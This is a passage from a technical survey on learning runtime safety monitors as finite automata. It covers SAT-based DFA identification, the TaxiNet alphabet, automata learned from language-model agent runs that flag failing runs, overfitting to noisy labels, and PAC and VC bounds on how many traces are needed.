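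These hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs use contrived tables. According to Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), researchers first responded to the hardness by using state merging to look for good local optima, then turned to exact methods once satisfiability solvers became powerful enough.

### Searching with a satisfiability solver

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Heule and Verwer, in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, translate the search for a DFA into such a formula. They build on Coste and Nicolas's idea of treating the task as graph colouring, where each colour is a state of the unknown DFA and the solver must assign a colour to every state of the prefix tree. Tree states with the same colour become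 one state of the DFA.

For a DFA with $k$ states, the formula uses three kinds of variables. The variable $x_{v,i}$ is true if tree state $v$ has colour $i$. The variable $y_{a,i,j}$ is true if the DFA moves from state $i$ to state $j$ on observation $a$. The variable $z_i$ is true if state $i$ is accepting. The formula requires the following:

- Every tree state has a colour: $x_{v,1} \vee \dots \vee x_{v,k}$.
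- Safe and unsafe states never share a colour: $\neg x_{v,i} \vee z_i$ for each safe $v$, and $\neg x_{w,i} \vee \neg z_i$ for each unsafe $w$.
- The colours of a parent and its child fix a transition: if observation $a$ leads from $u$ to $v$ in the tree, then $(x_{u,i} \wedge x_{v,j}) \Rightarrow y_{a,i,j}$.
- No state has two targets for one observation: $\neg y_{a,i,h} \vee \neg y_{a,i,j}$ for $h < j$.

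With three colours, the seven-trace example gives 51 variables and 130 of these conditions, which a modern solver handles easily. The formula stays small mainly because of the variables $y_{a,i,j}$. Its length grows with $k^2|V|$, where $|V|$ is the number of tree states. Without these variables, the formula would have to compare every pair of tree states, and its length would grow with $k^2|V|^2$.

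To find the smallest DFA, Heule and Verwer first look for a large group of tree states that all contradict one another, such as the start state, $m$ and $mm$ in the example. Each needs its own colour, so the size of the group is a lower bound for $k$. They start with $k$ at this bound and add a colour each time the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable. The first solution is a smallest consistent DFA, because $n$ is the minimum if $n$ colours work and $n-1$ don't (Smetsers, 2017, *Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem*). Proving that $n-1$ colours don't work is usually the slow part, since a naive solver repeats the proof for every renaming of the colours. Fixing the colours of the contradictory group in advance removes much of this repetition.

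The learned DFA agrees with every label and comes with a proof that no smaller DFA does, which is the strongest guarantee available in passive exact learning. Heule and Verwer tested the method on a benchmark of 810 random learning problems with DFAs of 4 to 21 states. Their encodings and two search methods based on state merging each solved every problem within about five minutes on a desktop computer of the time. The merging searches were faster on average, but the better SAT encoding was faster on the hardest problems.

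Later work has extended the approach to several automata at once. In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025), the solver looks for a set of small DFAs that all accept every safe trace, with at least one rejecting each unsafe trace. For runtime monitoring, these would be small monitors, any of which could raise the alarm. A person could inspect each one separately. One might cover skid marks and another shadows, if the solver happened to split them that way.

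### The alphabet of TaxiNet

A two-letter alphabet is far from what TaxiNet requires. Torfah and colleagues calculate its size for a coarse version of their training data. They divide the day into 16 values, with all the night hours as one, and distinguish 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 intervals for the aircraft's initial position, and whether there are skid marks. A DFA reads one symbol per step, so each combination of values needs its own symbol:

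$$16 \times 6 \times 4 \times 8 \times 2 = 6{,}144.$$

Doubling the number of position intervals would double this to 12,288, and Torfah and colleagues expect a good monitor to need finer divisions than these.

The SAT formula grows accordingly. A DFA with 10 states has $6{,}144 \times 10^2 = 614{,}400$ possible transitions, each with its own variable. But the lack of data is the more serious problem. Time, weather and initial position stay practically constant during a short run, and only the skid-mark value changes, so a run contains at most two different symbols. The 500 simulations behind the TaxiNet monitor can therefore cover at most 1,000 of the 6,144 symbols. For the other 84%, the prefix tree has no transitions, and merging can't create any. A DFA also treats similar symbols as unrelated letters, so what is learned about "3 pm, no cloud, no rain, 2 metres left, no marks" doesn't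 carry over to the same situation at 4 pm. Torfah and colleagues instead used decision trees, which can test a single feature and ignore the rest.

Learning is already hard with much smaller alphabets. StaMinA, a competition for learning models of software, used 100 random DFAs of about 50 states with alphabets of 2 to 50 symbols. On the hardest problems, with 50 symbols and an eighth of the training data, EDSM classified 52% of the test traces correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The SAT encoding alone did not help because it needed hundreds of millions of conditions.

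The competition's winner, Heule and Verwer's program DFASAT, reached 95% on these problems. It merges states greedily until the remaining problem is small enough, then calls the SAT solver. It repeats this with random variations to produce many small DFAs, and labels traces by their combined vote. Each DFA agrees with all the training labels, so the vote does too. However, this method doesn't prove minimality, because the solver only finds the smallest DFA that contains the greedy merges. Heule and Verwer argue that the smallest DFA is the wrong goal for software models, since it often combines states with no possible next events in common. Their program favours merges between states that have similar continuations in the accepted traces.

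This recipe would probably not work for a safety monitor. DFASAT uses the rejected traces only to rule out merges, because in StaMinA they were random deviations from correct behaviour and carried little information. TaxiNet's unsafe traces have causes, such as a shadow or a stretch of skid marks, so a learner should use these traces for more than ruling out merges. The voting rule is also unsuitable in its current form, because it accepted a trace if at least 10% of the DFAs did. A monitor with this rule could fail to raise an alarm even when nearly 90% of its automata rejected the trace.

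### State machines from the runs of language-model agents

Language-model agents have much smaller alphabets if one records only the type of each action, such as a search, an edit or a test run. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learn state machines from twelve public datasets of agent runs, each with an alphabet of 6 to 42 symbols. One dataset contains 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, which tries to resolve reported problems in software projects. Others contain runs of agents that use websites, operate a desktop computer or serve customers.

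Their method begins with a prefix tree but uses a much simpler merging rule, which combines all states that the tree reaches by the same action. The resulting machine has one state per action plus a start state, or 25 states for SWE-agent. The method then removes most transitions that occur only once in the data. The whole process takes about a tenth of a second or less, and the machines reproduce new runs almost perfectly. On SWE-agent, 99.9% of the steps in held-out runs follow a transition in the machine.

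But these machines don't fit the labels and aren't intended to. The construction ignores whether a run succeeded, and every state accepts. On the seven traces above, the rule would put $m$ and $mm$ into one state because both end in $m$, although one is safe and the other unsafe. A run's fit to the machine is therefore almost useless for predicting whether it succeeded. Fit alone ranks a failed run above a successful one about half the time, as chance would.

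No DFA over these symbols could fit all the SWE-agent labels, because 41 of the 1,730 different action sequences in the 2,000 runs occur among both the successful and the failed runs. An exact learner would first have to resolve these conflicting labels, or the team would have to record more about each action.

The team also ran RPNI and EDSM, but labelled every run as accepted. As expected, EDSM merged everything into a single state. RPNI still had 59,510 states on SWE-agent when it reached its time limit. Cho and colleagues say this is because RPNI can't merge safely without rejected traces. But by the rule described earlier, RPNI should then merge everything too, since no label contradicts any merge, so the figure probably reflects the team's own implementation. The comparison doesn't show how exact learning would perform with the success and failure labels, which were available for most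 of the datasets.

The labels are used only in a second stage, which predicts failure from a run's path through the machine. A classifier that sees the complete run ranks a failed SWE-agent run as more likely to fail than a successful one in 80% of pairs. On ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels, the figure is 89%. In all the other datasets, "failure" means that the agent did not complete its task, which may be harmless.

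A runtime monitor has to decide before the run is over. The team's monitor uses thresholds on two quantities: the cycle rate, which reflects how much the agent goes round in loops, and the number of different states it has visited. For SWE-agent, the team also tested thresholds on the cycle rate alone. The held-out set has 400 runs, of which 337 failed, so the published percentages translate into the following counts:

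| Alarm rule | Failed runs caught | False alarms on the 63 successful runs | Share of alarms that are correct (precision) | Average point of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 38 (11.3%) | 0 | 100% | 59% of the run |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 131 (38.9%) | 6 (10%) | 95.6% | 63% |
| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 220 (65.3%) | 23 (37%) | 90.5% | 47% |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 287 (85.2%) | 45 (71%) | 86.4% | 39% |
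| Both quantities | 322 (95.5%) | 53 (84%) | 85.9% | 32% |
| Alarm on every run | 337 (100%) | 63 (100%) | 84.3% | Start |

The strictest threshold gave no false alarms and caught 11.3% of the failures. With only 63 successful runs to test on, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6% (at 95% confidence). The threshold of 0.750 caught 85.2% of the failures at a precision of 86.4%. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 84.3%, because that share of the runs failed. At this threshold, the monitor also raised false alarms on roughly seven out of ten successful runs.

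For the monitor that uses both quantities, the paper gives $F_1 = 0.904$ and a lift of 1.02. $F_1$ combines the precision $P$ with the recall $R$, which is the share of failures caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.859 \times 0.955}{0.859 + 0.955} = 0.904.$$

The paper doesn't define lift formally, but its numbers match precision divided by the overall failure rate, $0.859 / 0.843 = 1.02$. Elsewhere, it describes a failure rate of 0.90 after a certain transition as a lift of 3.66 "over base rate", which fits the same definition. A lift of 1.02 means a run with an alarm is only 1.02 times as likely to fail as a run picked at random. Even perfect precision would give a lift of only $1/0.843 = 1.19$ here, because failures are common.

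The high $F_1$ thus comes mostly from the failure rate. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that raises an alarm on every run reaches 0.914, slightly more than the learned one. They also report that stopping each run at its alarm would save 68% of the computation. But it would also stop 53 of the 63 successful runs. The machine's features do seem to contain some early information, since rankings made after a quarter of the run place a failed run above a successful one in 66% of pairs.

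The monitor did somewhat better on a customer-service dataset about airline bookings, where its lift was 1.27 and its $F_1$ was 0.776. Raising an alarm on every run would give an $F_1$ of about 0.75. On a similar dataset about retail orders, the lift was 0.95, so a run with an alarm was less likely to fail than an average run.

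## Why a perfect fit can fail on new traces

An exact learner must find a monitor that reproduces every label, even the wrong ones. Fitting a wrong label may also change the monitor's verdicts on other traces. A monitor overfits when it matches chance features of the sample, such as these errors, and does worse on new traces as a result.

### One wrong label

Suppose the correct monitor for TaxiNet raises an alarm exactly when the latest observation is a skid mark ($m$) rather than a clear centreline ($c$). Two states are enough for this monitor. The training table contains all 15 traces of up to three observations, including the empty trace, and its only wrong label marks the unsafe trace $mcm$ as safe.

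No two-state DFA agrees with this table. The empty trace and $mc$ are both safe, but appending $m$ makes the first unsafe and, according to the table, leaves the second safe. They must therefore lead to different states, and the unsafe trace $m$ must lead to a third.

| State | Verdict | Next state on $c$ | Next state on $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No alarm | Start | On marks |
| On marks | Alarm | Marks ended | On marks |
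| Marks ended | No alarm | Start or Marks ended | Start or Marks ended |

The labels do not determine the last row, so there are four smallest consistent DFAs. All four miss $cmcm$ and $mmcm$, two of the eight unsafe traces of length four, neither of which is in the table. The worst of the four DFAs never leaves the third state once it enters it, so it raises no alarm after the first patch of skid marks ends and misses half of the eight traces.

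Adding correctly labelled traces can make the automaton larger still. Suppose the table contains every trace of up to $L$ observations, and the only wrong label is on an unsafe trace $w$ of length $L$. Take any two beginnings of $w$, both shorter than $w$, and append to each the part of $w$ that follows the longer one. The longer beginning becomes $w$, which is labelled safe in the table. The shorter one becomes a shorter trace that also ends in a skid mark, which is correctly labelled unsafe. The two beginnings must therefore lead to different states. Since $w$ has $L$ such beginnings, including the empty one, the DFA needs at least $L$ states. With $L = 10$, one wrong label among 2,047 raises the minimum from two states to at least ten. Because the DFA fits all the correct labels, its new errors occur only on traces of more than ten observations.

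In the extreme case, a monitor is just a lookup table of its training traces. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) gives the example of an automaton that accepts exactly the recorded safe traces. It would raise an alarm on every new trace, while an automaton that rejects exactly the recorded unsafe traces would never raise an alarm on a new one. Both would classify every training trace correctly, even if the labels were random. A perfect fit is therefore evidence for a monitor only if the hypothesis class is too small to fit arbitrary labels, a condition that PAC theory makes precise.

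### Why traces disagree

Labels can conflict for several reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that the driving simulator CARLA produced noticeably different runs from identical initial conditions. Collisions and the load on the computer contributed most to the differences, which is a problem for safety work because collisions are often the violations of interest. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test can pass once and fail the next time. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower figure for its own experiments, 1% to 5%, depending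 on what counts as a failure. Quantisation can also give identical inputs different labels. If the monitor rounds positions to the nearest metre, starts at 1.6 and 2.4 metres from the centreline both become 2 metres, even if only one of them ends in a violation.

A missing observation, such as skid marks further on, can also cause conflict. In both cases every label may be correct. But a label can also be wrong about what happened in the run, as when Cluitmans's simulator at first treated colliding cars as safe.

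Engineers can often tell these causes apart by rerunning a simulation with every setting unchanged. If the outcome varies, the simulator is nondeterministic. If each run repeats its outcome but two different runs share a trace, rounding or a missing observation has hidden the difference between them. If the outcome repeats but contradicts the label, the label is wrong. Checking the table for conflicts can miss wrong labels. For example, $mcm$ occurs only once, so no other row can contradict its label.

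The 2022 study of self-driving tests discarded its flaky cases. Discarding them is reasonable for a test suite but risky for a monitor, because the discarded runs are probably the ones near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### Why the cautious repair raises so many alarms

The conservative rule, which labels a trace unsafe if any copy of it is unsafe, removes every conflict between identical traces. But the more copies a trace has, the more likely it is that a rare simulator glitch will cause it to be labelled unsafe. The most common traces, which represent ordinary taxiing, are therefore the most likely to be wrongly labelled unsafe, and an exact learner must reproduce that error. Torfah and colleagues warn that people typically start to ignore a monitor that raises many alarms, which defeats its purpose. The rule also leaves $mcm$ wrongly labelled safe, because its only copy has that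 label.

### Trading training errors for a simpler monitor

The alternative is to let the monitor disagree with some of the labels, for example by limiting its size. No DFA with at most two states fits all 15 labels, so the learner looks for the one that disagrees with the fewest. This is the correct monitor, which disagrees only with the label of $mcm$.

A penalty on size does the same without a fixed limit. The learner minimises

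$$(\text{training errors}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of states}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of errors that it will accept to save one state. The correct monitor costs $1 + 2\lambda$, the three-state machines cost $3\lambda$, and a one-state machine that never raises an alarm costs $6 + \lambda$. The correct monitor is the cheapest for any $\lambda$ between 1 and 5. Below 1 the learner overfits, and above 5 it returns a monitor that is useless.

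Pruning starts from a machine that fits every training trace and removes the parts that few traces support. In the example, redirecting the $c$-transition from "On marks" back to the start state makes the third state unreachable and introduces one training error. Pruning can also remove the parts that detect a rare hazard, because few traces support them.

In *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020) limited automata to 5 or 10 states, penalised transitions between different states, and rewarded absorbing states, which keep their verdict permanently. Absorbing states would not suit TaxiNet, where the monitor must be able to hand control back. They compared the results with automata learned by prioritising training accuracy, then size. These are not strictly the smallest consistent DFAs, but they show what happens when a learner tries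 to fit every training trace. The tasks were to identify a player's goal, a household activity or a family of malware, so the results apply to safety monitors only by analogy.

| Dataset | Traces | Fitting everything: test accuracy (states) | With limit and penalties: test accuracy (states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island, a computer game | 893 | 46% (167) | 78% (4) |
| MIT-AR, sensors in a home | 283 | 36% (18) | 57% (3) |
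| BootCompleted, malware | 477 | 69% (321) | 59% (10) |
| BatteryLow, malware | 283 | 73% (325) | 60% (9) |

The small automata did far better on the first two datasets, which are noisy. On the malware dataset, the large automata did better than both the small ones and a neural network. Shvo and colleagues also found that a limit of ten states worked better than five on the malware dataset, so ten may still have been too few. A large automaton is therefore not always overfitted.

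Traces held out from training help to choose the limit or the penalty. Shvo and colleagues set aside 20% of the training traces for this on most datasets. For a monitor trained on windows, whole runs must be held out, because neighbouring windows overlap almost completely and a lookup table would score well on windows from runs in its training data. Held-out labels can also be wrong. If a random 2% of them are wrong, even a perfect monitor scores only about 98%, and if the labelling procedure makes the same mistake everywhere, a monitor that has learned the mistake scores best.

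### Learning automata from noisy labels

Some algorithms build the tolerance into the search for a DFA. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, extend Heule and Verwer's formula with a variable $f_v$ for each labelled state $v$ of the prefix tree. If $f_v$ is true, the solver may ignore the label. For a safe state, the old condition $\neg x_{v,i} \vee z_i$ becomes

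$$\neg x_{v,i} \vee z_i \vee f_v,$$

and further conditions allow at most $K$ of these variables to be true. With $K = 1$, the smallest solution for the 15 traces is the correct two-state monitor.

This flexibility makes the search much slower. Two tree states with opposite labels may now share a colour, so the solver can no longer fix the colours of a contradictory group in advance. Ulyantsev and colleagues tested DFAs of 5 to 10 states with 1% to 4% of the labels flipped. They stopped at 4% because an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a DFA by random changes, clearly did better above that level. Of the two methods, only the solver can prove that no DFA of a given size exists. For seven states, 350 traces and 1% noise, such a proof took 995 seconds on average. With 2% noise, the solver failed to finish most cases within half an hour. The engineers must also choose $K$, although they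 rarely know how many labels are wrong.

State merging can tolerate noise if a statistical test replaces the rule that one conflict blocks a merge. Sebban and Janodet modified RPNI this way in *On State Merging in Grammatical Inference*, using a test that compares proportions. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes a library in which users can define such rules. One of its examples rejects a merge only if the conflicts would be improbable at an assumed rate of wrong labels. Suppose that rate is 2% and a merge brings together 40 labels that should all agree. The chance of at least one wrong label is 55%, so a single conflict is no reason to reject the merge. The chance of ten or more is about 5 in a billion, so ten conflicts are a good reason to reject it.

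Another approach, *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024), trains the automaton like a neural network. It replaces each transition with a set of probabilities and adjusts them by gradient descent, so a wrong label adds to the training loss but doesn't rule out a solution. Training gradually pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 until the network behaves as a DFA. *DeepDFA* was more accurate than an exact SAT-based learner when 1% of the training labels were flipped, and also when the target had more than 20 states.

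Most of these tests flip labels at random, which probably makes them too easy. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Khmelnitsky et al., 2022) found that a learner that asks queries coped well with random noise but poorly with structured noise. Simulator errors that cluster around collisions are structured noise.

### When fitting the noise does little harm

A monitor that fits noisy labels perfectly can still classify new traces correctly. One five-state DFA reproduces all 15 labels, including the wrong one for $mcm$, and follows the correct two-state rule on every other trace. The three-state machines fit the same labels but err on infinitely many traces. A wrong label does more harm when fitting it changes the verdict on many other traces, and here the preference for the smallest machine leads to the worse choice. *Improvement of the State Merging Rule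 on Noisy Data* (Habrard et al.) reports a similar result for probabilistic automata, where a stricter merging rule produced larger automata that handled noise better.

Large neural networks often behave more like the five-state machine. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes how Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that image classifiers could fit completely random labels, even though the same kind of network predicted well when trained on real labels. Researchers use the term benign overfitting for cases where a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well. The paper argues that this isn't unique to deep learning, and reproduces it with Gaussian processes, an older statistical method.

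Proofs of benign overfitting need strong conditions. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), the most complete results are for linear regression, when the learner picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights and the data vary in many more directions than there are samples. Classification is less well understood, but *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) proves that benign overfitting can occur with noisy labels for linear classifiers that maximise the margin between the classes. For neural networks, *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results require many more input dimensions than data points.

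A TaxiNet monitor that reads a handful of features over ten steps has a few dozen inputs and hundreds of training runs, so these results don't apply to it. A monitor that reads camera images would come closer to meeting their conditions.

The overfitting is usually "tempered", meaning that it still adds some error however much data there is. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives such an error floor for networks that fit corrupted labels in regression, and the floor grows with the share of corrupted labels. Good average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most for safety. If 2% of traces are unsafe, a monitor that misses half of them loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

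None of these results concerns safety monitors. The closest evidence comes from *TraCeS* (2025), which trains an estimator of safety violations on labelled trajectories and uses it to keep a learning agent within an unknown safety limit. With 1,000 labelled trajectories per run and up to 10% of the labels flipped at random, the agent's safety cost stayed near or below the limit, and its reward fell slightly. With 20% flipped, the safety cost sometimes rose slightly above the limit. The estimator tolerated moderate noise, apparently by becoming more cautious. But the experiment measured the agent's behaviour and not whether the estimator had fitted the wrong labels, so it is evidence of robustness to noise, not of benign overfitting.

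## The PAC guarantee and the number of traces it needs

A monitor that reproduces every training label can still misclassify many new traces. PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, bounds the probability of this. It assumes that all traces, in training and in service, are independent draws from the same probability distribution $D$. For TaxiNet, the Scenic program and the flight simulator together determine $D$.

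With $c$ for the target monitor, the error of a learned monitor $M$ is the probability that the two disagree on a new trace:

$$\mathrm{err}(M) = \Pr_{\tau \sim D}\,[\,M(\tau) \neq c(\tau)\,].$$

A learner meets the PAC requirement for a hypothesis class $H$ if, for every target in $H$ and every distribution $D$, enough training traces give

$$\Pr\,[\,\mathrm{err}(M) \le \varepsilon\,] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

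The probability in the second formula is over training tables, so a team cannot tell from the guarantee whether its own table is one of the unlucky ones.

Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, call this model distribution-free, because the engineers don't need to know $D$. They point out that this is less demanding than it sounds. A trace that almost never occurs in training also almost never occurs in service, so a wrong verdict on it adds almost nothing to the error. (For a safety monitor this is a mixed blessing, since a rare hazard can disappear inside $\varepsilon$.)

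### How many traces rule out every bad monitor

For a finite class, the number of traces follows from a short calculation. Call a monitor bad if its error exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad monitor agrees with the label of a random trace with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so it agrees with all $N$ labels in the table with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The learner may pick any monitor that fits, so the table has to rule out all the bad ones at once. There are at most $|H|$ of them, and the probability that at least one survives is at most the sum of their individual probabilities:

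$$|H|\,(1-\varepsilon)^N \;\le\; |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to at most $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln |H| + \ln (1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The earlier formula gives 312.5 million DFAs for five states and the two observations "clear" and "skid marks". With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the bound is 2,417 traces. The probability that one particular bad DFA fits all 2,417 labels is about 3 in 100 billion. Multiplying this by 312.5 million shows that the probability that any bad DFA fits them all is less than 1%.

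Raising the confidence by lowering $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% adds only 460 traces, while lowering $\varepsilon$ by the same factor would multiply the requirement by 100. The size of the alphabet matters far more than the confidence level. With the 6,144 symbols of the coarse TaxiNet data, five-state DFAs need about 4.9 million traces. If each trace came from its own 30-second run, the simulator would have to cover 4.7 years of taxiing.

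That number is large mainly because of the choice of class. The same TaxiNet observations can be encoded as answers to 35 yes-or-no questions: 16 about the time of day, 6 about cloud type, 4 about rain, 8 about position and one about skid marks. Another class consists of monitors that raise an alarm exactly when every condition on a list holds, such as "no cloud, not 6 am, not 7 am" and so on up to noon. Each question appears on the list with the answer yes, with the answer no, or not at all, so there are $3^{35}$ such monitors, and 4,306 traces are enough. These monitors cannot track history, and each describes only one kind of hazard. But they can ignore the hour, unlike the DFAs, and so generalise from 3 pm to 4 pm.

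### A perfect fit can be a PAC monitor

The calculation holds however the learner finds its monitor, as long as the monitor fits every label and comes from a small enough class. The SAT-based learner that returns a consistent DFA is therefore a PAC learner, given enough independent traces. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer and three co-authors proved a general form of this. If a polynomial-time method always finds a nearly smallest hypothesis that fits the observations, it is also a polynomial-time learner in Valiant's sense.

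The chapter *Occam's Razor* in Kearns and Vazirani's 1994 textbook explains the result as compression. If a learner can describe its monitor in $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible monitors, so $\ln|H|$ is at most $b \ln 2$. A short monitor that reproduces thousands of labels has compressed them, which is unlikely to happen by luck. If coin tosses decided the labels of 100 different traces, the chance that any five-state DFA over two observations would fit them all is less than 1 in $10^{21}$. A lookup table can fit any labels, but it takes more than one bit per trace, so the bound on its error is above $\ln 2$, or 69%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

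*On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) describes Occam algorithms as only weakly approximating the smallest consistent hypothesis, so the monitor doesn't have to be the smallest one. Under the textbook's definition, the monitor's description can grow with the number of traces $N$, as long as it grows more slowly than $N^\beta$ for some $\beta < 1$. The number of traces the theorem requires goes to infinity as $\beta$ approaches 1.

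Engineers seldom know the size of the smallest DFA before a learner looks for it. If the solver tries one state, then two, and stops at five, the bound for five-state machines no longer applies as it stands, because the solver used the traces to choose the size. Dividing $\delta$ among the sizes in advance fixes this. For example, size $n$ can be given $\delta/(n(n+1))$, which adds up to $\delta$ over all sizes. For five states this requires $\ln(30)/0.01$, or 340, more traces.

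The result also has less to do with simplicity than its name suggests. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* warns that the original papers and textbooks can give the impression that the mathematics justifies Ockham's razor as a principle of knowledge. The bound holds for any small class fixed in advance, even one of 300 million bizarre, complicated monitors. If no monitor in the class fits the labels, the engineers learn only that they chose the wrong class.

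Label noise affects the guarantee in a similar way. If a monitor from a small class fits all the noisy labels, the calculation still holds, and the monitor's verdicts will match at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of future noisy labels. Usually, no such monitor exists. Disambiguation can change the labels so that one does, but the proof then no longer applies, because the conservative rule changes the label of one row based on another row and the labelled traces are no longer independent.

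PAC learning is also connected to identification, the other sense of exact learning. Ozaki (2021) notes in *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* that a learner that identifies every target with equivalence queries can also work in the PAC model, where random traces replace the queries.

### When no monitor fits every label

An agnostic learner picks the monitor with the fewest training errors. To trust this choice, the engineers need every monitor's training error to be close to its true error. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the probability. If a monitor has true error $p$ and errs on a share $\hat p$ of $N$ independent traces, then

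$$\Pr\,[\,|\hat p - p| \ge t\,] \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

Take $t = \varepsilon/2$ and add up the probabilities over the whole class. If every monitor's training error is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, the chosen monitor can look better than it is by $\varepsilon/2$, and the best one can look worse by the same amount. The chosen monitor's error is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. This requires

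$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

| Hypothesis class | $\ln\lvert H\rvert$ | Traces if some monitor fits every label | Traces in the agnostic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state DFAs, 2 observations | 19.6 | 2,417 | 497,000 |
| Lists of conditions on 35 yes-or-no questions | 38.5 | 4,306 | 875,000 |
| Five-state DFAs, 6,144 observations | 49,445 | 4.9 million | 989 million |

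All three rows use $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$. The number of traces jumps between the columns because $1/\varepsilon^2$ replaces $1/\varepsilon$. When the right monitor makes no errors, a single error is enough to rule out another monitor. But if the best monitor errs on 30% of traces and a rival on 31%, it takes thousands of traces to distinguish the difference from chance. When the best monitor's error rate is close to zero, sharper inequalities give a number of traces between those in the two columns.

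Wrong labels do less damage if they are purely random. Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, assume that each trace first gets its correct label, and that noise then flips the label with a fixed probability $\eta$ below one half, independently of everything else. A monitor with true error $e$ disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate $\eta + e(1-2\eta)$. The correct monitor still has the lowest rate, but noise shrinks its lead. With 10% of labels flipped, it disagrees with 10% of them, and a monitor with a true error of 1% disagrees with 10.8%. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to this smaller gap gives Angluin and Laird's bound,

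$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

For five-state DFAs over two observations, that comes to about 777,000 traces at 10% noise and 12.4 million at 40%. Their learner doesn't need to be given the noise rate $\eta$, because it can estimate $\eta$ from the data.

These figures are pessimistic. A bad monitor can beat the correct one only on the traces where their verdicts differ, and only if noise has flipped at least half of those labels. Bounding the probability of that event directly gives

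$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,\bigl(1 - 2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\bigr)},$$

which is the noise-free bound when $\eta = 0$, about 6,000 traces at 10% noise and 120,000 at 40%. Random noise therefore costs a moderate factor and not an extra $1/\varepsilon$. Simulator errors that cluster around collisions don't fit this model, and for them the agnostic bound is the safe one to use.

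Both results concern only the number of traces. Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the monitor with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general.

### Infinitely many monitors

A rule such as "raise an alarm if the speed exceeds $\theta$" has a real-valued threshold, so the class is infinite and $\ln|H|$ gives no finite bound. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the size of such a class. It is the largest number $d$ for which some set of $d$ traces can receive all $2^d$ possible labellings from monitors in the class. The class of speed rules has VC dimension 1. Any single trace can receive either label, depending on $\theta$, but no choice of $\theta$ labels the slower of two traces unsafe and the faster one safe.

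*Sharpening Occam's Razor* gives the resulting upper bound on the traces that a consistent learner needs. With logarithms to base 2, it is

$$\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\left(d \log_2\frac{12}{\varepsilon} + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

For the speed rule with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the general bound is about 7,150 traces, but a direct argument shows that 459 are enough. Suppose the learner sets $\theta$ to the highest speed among the safe training traces. It then errs only on speeds between that value and the true threshold, so its error exceeds 1% only if every training trace missed the 1% of traffic just below the threshold. The general bound is more than 15 times as large because it covers every class of VC dimension 1 and every consistent learner.

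The VC dimension $d$ of a finite class $H$ is at most $\log_2|H|$, because labelling $d$ traces in all $2^d$ ways takes at least $2^d$ monitors. For five-state DFAs over two observations, the dimension is at most 28. With 6,144 symbols, even two-state DFAs can label the one-symbol traces in every possible way, so the dimension is at least 6,144. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that, for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, no learner can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every target and distribution from fewer than $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ traces, however much computing power it has. With 6,144 symbols, this lower bound is about 19,000 traces. The 4.9 million may be a large overestimate, but no analysis could have given such a guarantee from the 500 simulations used for the TaxiNet monitor.

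DFAs of unlimited size can label any finite set of traces in any way, so their VC dimension is infinite. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1989 that such classes are not PAC-learnable in the distribution-free sense. A monitor designer therefore has to limit the DFA's size or use more traces for larger DFAs, as in the division of $\delta$ above.

### Enough traces and still no algorithm

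Even when there are enough traces to determine a good DFA, there may be no fast way to find it. The hardness results of Gold and of Pitt and Warmuth imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC-learn $n$-state DFAs if it must answer with a DFA of at most $n^k$ states, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. But a monitor doesn't have to be a DFA, and a neural network would do just as well if it gave the right verdicts.

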